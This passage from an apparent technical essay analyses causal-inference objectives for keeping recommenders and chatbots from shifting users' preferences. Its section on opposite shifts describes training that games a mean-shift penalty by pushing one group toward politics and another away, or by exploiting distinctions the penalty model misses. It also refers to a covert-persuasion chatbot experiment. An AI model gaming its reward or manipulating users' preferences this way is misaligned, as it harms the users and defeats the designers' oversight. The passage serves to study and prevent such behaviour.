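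The models' typical error was 20 to 22 points, and actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so the models did little better than predicting the average change for everybody. Adding people's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. The tested models are older, and current models may do better. But the tested models also had the person's replies, which a training system would not yet have when choosing its next message.

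### Predicting a change and predicting an effect

A perfect forecast of how much a person's preferences will change does not show how much of the change the AI caused. Suppose the election campaign raises Ana's interest by 35 points and Ben's by 5, and the recommender affects neither of them. A model that predicts changes of 35 and 5 is exactly right, but neither number measures the recommender's effect.

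Some of the models' predictive success on the belief-shift benchmark could come from changes of this kind, because the models knew the first rating and unusually low ratings tend to rise the next time anyway. Shen and colleagues gave everyone a conversation with a chatbot, so their data do not show how much the ratings would have changed without one.

The table compares four things that a model might predict about Ana.

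| Prediction | What researchers can check it against |
|---|---|
| Her score in March with the recommender | Her observed score |
| Her change from January to March | Her two observed scores |
| The average effect on people like her | A randomized experiment on such people |
| The recommender's effect on her | Nothing, because one of the two outcomes is missing |

A simulator that succeeds on the first two predictions may still fail on the others. Laudy points out that if a simulator represents one condition well and the other badly, it could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about the unobserved ones. He therefore recommends comparing a simulator's average effects with those from a randomized experiment.

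Digital twins have a mixed record on such comparisons. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on 16 effects from classic psychology experiments that had appeared in the matching human sample. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the language model. All but one of the models reversed the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue with something because they have already paid for it. Telling the twins the date or describing current events also did little to improve their predictions of people's attitudes during the Covid pandemic. A twin of Ana that responded so weakly to events would poorly predict how an election campaign would have affected her.

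Moore and colleagues found that simulated people can also respond to persuasion in ways that real people probably would not. They had a crude persuader repeat a single sentence saying that a claim was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the listener changed its belief more in response to this than to real arguments from a capable AI. In one extreme case, its belief rose from 0.03 to 0.92. Their own simulator, which tracks a network of related beliefs and updates it after each message, changed less in response to the crude persuader. A company that tested versions of its chatbot on the ordinary simulated listeners could badly misjudge which one influenced people most.

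Moore and colleagues also compared their simulators with real people who had similar starting beliefs, using 76 participants and one claim. When they predicted a participant's final beliefs from those of another participant who started with similar beliefs, the average error was 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three simulators had errors between 0.143 and 0.145. The gaps are small, and they treat the result as a pilot. It suggests that the simulators predicted a person's final beliefs about as accurately as matching that person with one other participant did.

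Suppose a developer asks a twin of Ana for her March score twice, once with the recommender and once without. Separate requests to a language model use separate random numbers, so the difference between the two answers includes random variation unrelated to Ana. The developer could fix the random seed, ask for both answers in one request, or have the model first write a detailed profile and derive both answers from it. Laudy warns that these methods impose a relationship between the two outcomes without evidence that it is the real one.

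Researchers can still test predictions of how effects differ between groups. Suppose a model predicts an effect of 30 points for half the users and 5 points for the other half. A randomized experiment within each half can show whether the average effects are close to 30 and 5, though not how much the effects vary among users in each half.

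## When average effects are enough to train an AI system

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy to raise its average reward over many users. The recommender's effect on Ana matters only as one small part of that average. Designers can therefore use an objective that refers to what people would have wanted without the system, as long as they can calculate its average from randomized groups, without knowing what the same person would want both with and without the system.

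### Rewards that add up across worlds

Suppose a platform can give each user either a baseline feed (option 0) or the recommender (option 1). A score for giving a person option a is additive if

score(a) = w_0(a, Y(0)) + w_1(a, Y(1)) + h(Y(0), Y(1)).

The terms w_0 and w_1 each depend on only one of the person's outcomes, so researchers can average w_0 over the baseline group and w_1 over the recommender group. The term h can combine the outcomes in any way, but it is the same whichever option the person gets, so it cancels out when we compare two policies.

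Koch and Imai (2025) proved in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that experimental data determine the difference in average score between any two policies if and only if the score is additive. This result holds when researchers assign options at random and everyone has some chance of getting each one.

For example, suppose 40 percent of users would be satisfied with the baseline and 50 percent with the recommender. Let h now stand for the share whom the recommender harms, meaning those who would be satisfied only with the baseline. The share it helps is then 0.1 + h. If each person helped counts +1 and each person harmed counts −1, the recommender's score relative to the baseline is

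(0.1 + h) − h = 0.1,

whatever h is. If each person harmed counts −2, the score is

(0.1 + h) − 2h = 0.1 − h.

Since h can be anything from 0 to 0.4, this score can be anything from −0.3 to 0.1, so the experiment does not show whether the recommender is better or worse than the baseline.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe a simple check for yes-or-no outcomes called gain equality. It holds when the value of treating someone the treatment helps plus the value of treating someone it harms equals the value of treating someone who does well either way plus the value of treating someone who does badly either way. If help counts as +1, harm as −1, and no effect as 0, both sums are zero. If harm counts as −2 instead, the sums are unequal.

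When the score is additive, a platform can use one experiment to evaluate policies that nobody has tried. In the earlier example of new and long-standing users, 60 percent of each group would favour politics if new users got the recommender and long-standing users got the baseline. The platform can calculate this without running that policy, because the experiment provides the average for each group under each option.

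An additive score can even account for options a person did not get. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone before trial, and who wants to avoid harsh decisions when a milder one would have prevented a new crime. Similarly, a platform might choose between a chronological feed, mild personalization and strong personalization, and subtract 0.1 from the score for strong personalization whenever the mild version would have satisfied the user.

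Suppose strong personalization would satisfy 52 percent of users and the chronological feed 50 percent. Strong personalization scores 0.51 and ranks above the chronological feed if mild personalization would satisfy 10 percent, but scores 0.48 and ranks below it if mild personalization would satisfy 40 percent. An ordinary reward cannot reproduce this reversal, because it compares two options using only their own outcomes. Koch and Imai show that additive scores can produce such rankings only when there are at least three options, since with two, every additive score ranks policies the same way as some ordinary reward.

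### Which objectives an experiment can score

A charge for each point by which the system raises a person's interest in politics is additive. Its average is the charge multiplied by E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. But the baseline average is the same for every policy, so this charge just rewards the system for making people less interested in politics. To discourage shifts in both directions, designers could penalize the square of the mean shift:

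λ(E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)])²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Designers can calculate the squared mean shift from two averages and convert it into a reward for each user, even though it is not an average of individual scores. If the current mean shift is +5 points and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, a small further rise in the average increases the penalty by 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 unit per point. Training can therefore subtract 1 from each user's reward for every point of interest in politics, then update that amount as the mean shift changes.

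The table compares this kind of objective with others that designers might want.

| Objective | What a randomized experiment provides | What the objective can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Identified | Opposite shifts that cancel out |
| Mean shift by subgroup | Identified, if researchers measure the subgroups before assignment | Opposite shifts within a subgroup |
| Distance between population distributions | Identified | People who trade places |
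| Mean absolute individual change | Only bounded | Whether people move up or down |
| Share harmed | Only bounded | How badly each person is harmed |
| Path-specific utility | Identified under cross-world independence, for one time step and with all common causes of taste and satisfaction measured | Changes in taste that the system has no incentive to cause |

Stronger assumptions would identify the two objectives marked "only bounded". For example, if the recommender never lowers anyone's interest, the mean absolute change equals the mean shift. Koch and Imai prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, every score becomes additive if the options can be ordered so that no one does worse with a later option than with an earlier one. As explained earlier, such an assumption is doubtful for recommenders.

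### Opposite shifts that cancel out

Suppose a recommender raises interest in politics by 20 points among users who already watch political videos and lowers it by 20 points among users who prefer cooking. If each group is half the population, the mean shift is zero, and any penalty on the mean shift is also zero.

A penalty on the mean shift can even cause this behaviour. Suppose that raising the political half's interest in politics by 20 points adds an average of 3 units of engagement per user across the whole population, and that lowering the cooking fans' interest in politics by 20 points reduces that average by 1 unit. Without a penalty, training favours raising the political half's interest and leaving the cooking fans alone, for a gain of 3. With a penalty of 0.5 units for each point of mean shift in either direction, raising only the political half's interest gives 3 − 5 = −2, because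 the mean shifts by 10 points. Moving the two halves in opposite directions keeps the mean the same, so there is no penalty and the result is 3 − 1 = 2. The penalty therefore makes training favour pushing the cooking fans away from politics.

Designers can close this loophole by applying the penalty separately to users whom the system can tell apart. Let O stand for everything the system observes about a user when it chooses an action a. The penalty is then proportional to

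E[ |E[Y(a) − Y(0) | O]| ],

the average size of the mean shift among users with the same O. The system's choices can depend on a user only through O. If it systematically pushes some users up and others down, those users must differ in O, and their shifts cannot cancel out.

The table shows what happens in the example when the penalty uses less information than the system has.

| Information the penalty uses | Mean shift in each group | Average size of the mean shift |
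|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Age, when each age group is half politics fans and half cooking fans | 0 | 0 |
| A record of past viewing that is wrong for a quarter of each half | +10 and −10 | 10 |
| Past viewing, as the system observes it | +20 and −20 | 20 |

If the penalty is calculated using all the information the system has, it is 0.5 × 20 = 10 units, far more than the 2 units of engagement that the opposite shifts would add. If it is calculated using age alone, it is zero, even though the designers have divided users into subgroups.

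Conditioning on O is not quite enough if the system also makes random choices. For example, it could flip a coin for each cooking fan and show political videos after heads and anti-political satire after tails. These users have the same O, but their preferences shift in opposite directions depending on the flip. The formula handles this case if designers calculate the mean shift separately for each action before averaging.

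Observations made after the system has started to influence people are harder to handle. By February, O includes Ana's clicks on January's recommendations. Comparing her with baseline users who have similar clicks would not be a randomized comparison, because the recommender helped produce hers. The platform would have to randomize again in February, among users with the same history, and measure the effect of February's action from that point on.

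A user's history may also contain thousands of videos, so no two users have the same O. Designers then have to estimate the conditional averages with a model, such as a causal forest. If the recommender can distinguish two kinds of user whom the model treats as the same, opposite shifts can cancel out again. Training would tend to find such gaps, since the recommender can use them to increase engagement without a penalty. The model that calculates the penalty should therefore have at least the same data as the recommender and be able to draw distinctions at least as fine.

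### Differences the system cannot see

Users with the same O can respond differently because of traits the system does not observe. For an additive reward, these hidden differences don't affect which action is best. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, explain why using the example of a doctor who does not know some characteristic of a patient. The doctor could work out the chance of recovery for each possible value of the characteristic and average these chances, weighted by how common each value is, but the result would just be the overall recovery rate among such patients, which the doctor could have used from the start.

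Hidden differences can matter a lot if the penalty depends on absolute individual change. Suppose half of the users with the same O would score 40 on the baseline and half would score 60, and the system cannot distinguish the two groups. The system can take action A, after which half the users score 45 and half score 65, or action B, after which half score 42 and half score 62. The table shows the possible effects if A keeps users in the same order.

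| Action | Users at 40 move to | Users at 60 move to | Mean shift | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 65 | +5 | 5 |
| B, if users keep their order | 42 | 62 | +2 | 2 |
| B, if users trade places | 62 | 42 | +2 | 20 |

A penalty on the mean shift favours B. A penalty on absolute individual change favours B if users keep their order, but A if they swap positions. The scores after B have the same distribution in both cases, so the designers cannot learn from an experiment which action to prefer under the second penalty.

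Training on engagement cannot favour such trades, however. The two versions of B produce the same distribution of tastes, so they produce the same amount of engagement if engagement depends only on O, the action and a user's resulting taste. People might still trade places as a side effect, but this would not raise engagement. Among users the system cannot tell apart, any shift that raises engagement must do so by changing the distribution of their tastes or behaviour, which experiments can detect.

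### A wrong baseline can still remove the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the path-specific objective removes the incentive to change users' preferences even if the stand-in for their default preferences is inaccurate. The stand-in must not depend on the action, even indirectly, so that changing what the user wants has no effect on the preferences used to compute the score.

In the earlier example, ordinary training led the system to choose a political programme for Ana because it would raise her chance of clicking on a political video to 55 percent, compared with 40 percent for a cooking video. Suppose designers replace the 55 with 47.5, the average score of all the baseline users in the eight-user experiment. The political programme still scores higher than the cooking one, 47.5 to 40, but it would score the same if it left Ana's interest unchanged, so training no longer rewards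 the system for raising that interest.

An average can thus remove the incentive without revealing anything about Ana's own counterfactual, but it can still lead to a poor choice of programme. If her score under the default would have been 20, she would have preferred cooking. A more specific average, for baseline users who did not previously follow politics, is 25, and using it selects cooking for her. The more specific average improves the recommendations, but both averages remove the incentive equally well.

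Designers can easily make the stand-in depend on the action by accident. Suppose they update it every month to match Ana's current preferences, and training credits each recommendation with all later clicks. If political videos in January raise the stand-in for February, January's recommendation then earns a higher score because it changed her. To avoid this, training must score everything that follows the January decision with a value fixed before that decision.

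A baseline group can have a similar problem if its members hear from people who use the recommender. If Ana forwards political videos to Ben, who is in the baseline group, the recommender affects the average that is supposed to be independent of it. One user's effect on the average would be tiny, but a policy that influences millions of people could move it noticeably.

Farquhar and colleagues find a related weakness in context swapping, an earlier method that repeatedly moves recommenders between groups of users so that they do not benefit from the changes they cause. Because the recommenders return to the same groups after a fixed number of steps, the method weakens the incentive to cause these changes but does not remove it. In their simulation, context swapping reduced preference drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

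Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental changes. A penalty on the mean shift discourages those too, but it gives the system an incentive to control people's preferences, as the example of opposite shifts showed. Designers could train with a stand-in and keep a randomized baseline group to measure how much preferences have changed. But repeatedly selecting the policies with the smallest measured shift would bring back some of the pressure to make shifts cancel out.

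### The dispute over individual harm

Statisticians disagree about whether decisions should depend on individual harm. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that they should. They describe a trial in which 10 percent of patients die with a drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. A policymaker who counts deaths may not care which is true. But if the drug also relieved pain, a patient with mild pain would want it only if it were harmless, while one in unbearable pain might accept the risk.

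Dawid and Senn call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on individual harm. They would treat a patient whenever the average effect, given everything known about the patient, is positive. If the goal is recovery, no other rule using the same information leads to more recoveries. Whenever a rule based on individual harm recommends something different, following it leaves more patients ill, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

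In Mueller and Pearl's main example, a drug raises survival from 21 to 49 percent in a randomized trial, for men and women alike. They then add data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. Of the men, 70 percent took the drug, and the survival rate was 70 percent whether they took it or not. From the combined data, Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent, while it saves 28 percent of women and kills none.

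Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that researchers can detect the same harm from averages if they condition on which treatment a man would choose. Men who would choose the drug are 70 percent of all men, and 70 percent of them survive with it. These survivors make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of all men, which equals the trial's overall survival rate with the drug. Men who would avoid the drug must therefore all die if they take it, although 70 percent of them survive without it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose the drug all die without it. The average effect of the drug on survival is +70 percentage points for men who would choose it and −70 for those who would avoid it.

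A doctor who knows this can let each man choose his treatment, and 70 percent will survive. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data, the combined data show that somebody is harmed if and only if they show a harmful average effect among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would avoid it. The result is about detecting harm and does not determine how many people are harmed.

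For a recommender, this is a reason to ask users which feed they would prefer before assigning one at random. Their answers might distinguish people the recommender serves well from people it pushes in a direction they do not want. The penalty on mean shifts could then use those answers along with the rest of O.

Some people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, interpret "do no harm" to mean that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. This gives harm more weight than benefit, so the score is no longer additive.

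Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) object in *Russian roulette* that such weights can lead to an absurd choice. Suppose someone must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes of the two guns are independent, switching to the safer gun has a 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 chance of saving a person who would have died and a 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 chance of killing a person who would have lived. If a life saved by switching counts half as much as a life lost by switching, the net value of switching is 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so a person following the rule would choose the more dangerous gun.

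Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a suspect or require cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14 percent of suspects but cause the rearrest of another 12 percent. They think a judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes than to the harm it prevents. In their view, the roulette example shows only that these weights are wrong for roulette.

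Another objection is that minimizing harm can lead to circular choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three tuberculosis treatments, whose outcomes they rank from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

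However we pair the outcomes, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. Ranking treatments by expected utility cannot produce such a cycle. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5.

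Koch and colleagues agree that preferences over the outcomes that happen can be circular when they depend on the menu of available options. They prove that the preferences are consistent if we define them over all of a person's potential outcomes, including those that do not happen. This proof answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not help anyone estimate the share of people harmed.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) extend the argument about individual harm to AI agents. They argue that standard machine learning algorithms, which cannot reason about counterfactuals, are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment. Using a model of how patients respond to different doses of a drug, they find doses that are significantly less harmful than those the usual method would select, but no less effective. They fitted the model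 to data from randomized trials, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about individual responses as well as on the data.

Dawid and Senn's argument is strongest when everyone agrees which outcome is better. If one rule saves ten more lives than another, it is hard to object that it saves different people. Preferences are different, because making Ana more political does not compensate for making Ben less so. Designers have good reason to care about both changes, but to train directly on experimental averages, they must express that concern through groups. Penalizing mean shifts among users with the same O addresses much of the concern, because it covers every difference between users that the system could exploit.

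### Training against the worst case

Designers who still want to give extra weight to individual harm could train a system on the worst value that the data allow. In the satisfaction example, let each person harmed count w times as much as each person helped. The recommender's score relative to the baseline is then

(0.1 + h) − wh = 0.1 − (w − 1)h.

In the worst case, h = 0.4 and the score is positive only if w is less than 1.25. A designer who considered harm 30 percent more important than benefit would then have to reject the recommender, even though it might not harm anyone.

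Ben-Michael and colleagues use a less severe rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong policy. The largest possible loss from rejecting the recommender is 0.1, which occurs if it harms nobody. The largest possible loss from accepting it is 0.4(w − 1) − 0.1. The rule therefore accepts the recommender if w is less than 1.5.

Better information about users allows less cautious decisions. If this information lowered the upper bound on h from 40 to 15 percent, as past viewing did in an earlier example, the limit on w would rise from 1.25 to 1.67 under the worst-case rule and from 1.5 to 2.33 under Ben-Michael and colleagues' rule.

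Another approach sets a limit on the share of people harmed and then looks for the best policy within it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes treating a random 5 percent of people as a trivial way to keep this share below 5 percent. The platform in the example could do slightly better, since at most 40 percent of its users can be harmed. It could give the recommender to a random 12.5 percent of all users and harm at most 5 percent, but satisfaction would then rise by only 1.25 points instead of 10. Doing much better requires predicting which people the treatment would harm and not treating them.

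Designers might also focus on the people who are worst affected. Kallus shows that experiments can only put bounds on the average effect in a group such as the worst-affected tenth of the population. In the satisfaction example, the recommender might leave everyone in that tenth as satisfied as before, or make all of them dissatisfied. A system trained to guard against the second possibility would usually keep to the baseline.

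*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much harm each person in the data suffered, instead of using the worst case, and subtracts a penalty for that harm from the person's outcome. It then applies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the adjusted data. The paper's guarantee on the resulting policy's quality includes the error in the harm estimates. More data will eliminate that error only if the assumptions that link each person's two outcomes are correct.

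### How many users it takes to detect a small shift

Even when an experiment identifies an average, it may need a lot of people to measure it. In the experiment with a manipulative chatbot, the standard deviation of belief shifts was 25 points among people with the ordinary chat window. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a mean shift of 1 point, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need

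2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

people in each group. Detecting half a point takes four times as many, or about 39,000 per group. Detecting a 1-point shift in each of 50 subgroups of equal size takes 490,000.

Adjusting for people's earlier scores reduces these sample sizes. If scores before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained variance falls to 36 percent of the original, and about 3,500 people per group are enough. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion had 3,160 participants in three groups. If the groups were equal in size, then without this adjustment the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25.

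A platform with ten million users could test about a thousand policies at once, with 9,800 users each. But a training run may update the policy many thousands of times, so running a new experiment for each update would be impractical. It would also be slow, since a platform that measures preferences after three months can complete only four rounds a year.

Testing many policies also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose a platform tests 100 policies that all shift preferences by the same amount, with 9,800 users each. Each policy's average has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 0.6 points too low by chance. The platform would need to test that policy again on new users before trusting its result.

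Feedback on a single conversation is even noisier. If a chatbot shifts beliefs by 1 point on average, one user's score afterwards will still typically differ from the baseline average by about 25 points for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A training algorithm can learn from such noisy rewards only by averaging over thousands of similar conversations.

Designers could use randomized experiments to train a model that predicts the average effect of each kind of conversation, then use its predictions as rewards when training the chatbot. They would have to assign the kinds of conversation at random, for instance by randomly varying how strongly the chatbot argues. Otherwise, differences between users could look like effects of the chatbot, because people who start political conversations already differ from people who ask for recipes. Training would push the chatbot towards conversations unlike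 those in the experiments, where the model's predictions are least reliable, so the designers would have to run new experiments as the chatbot changed.
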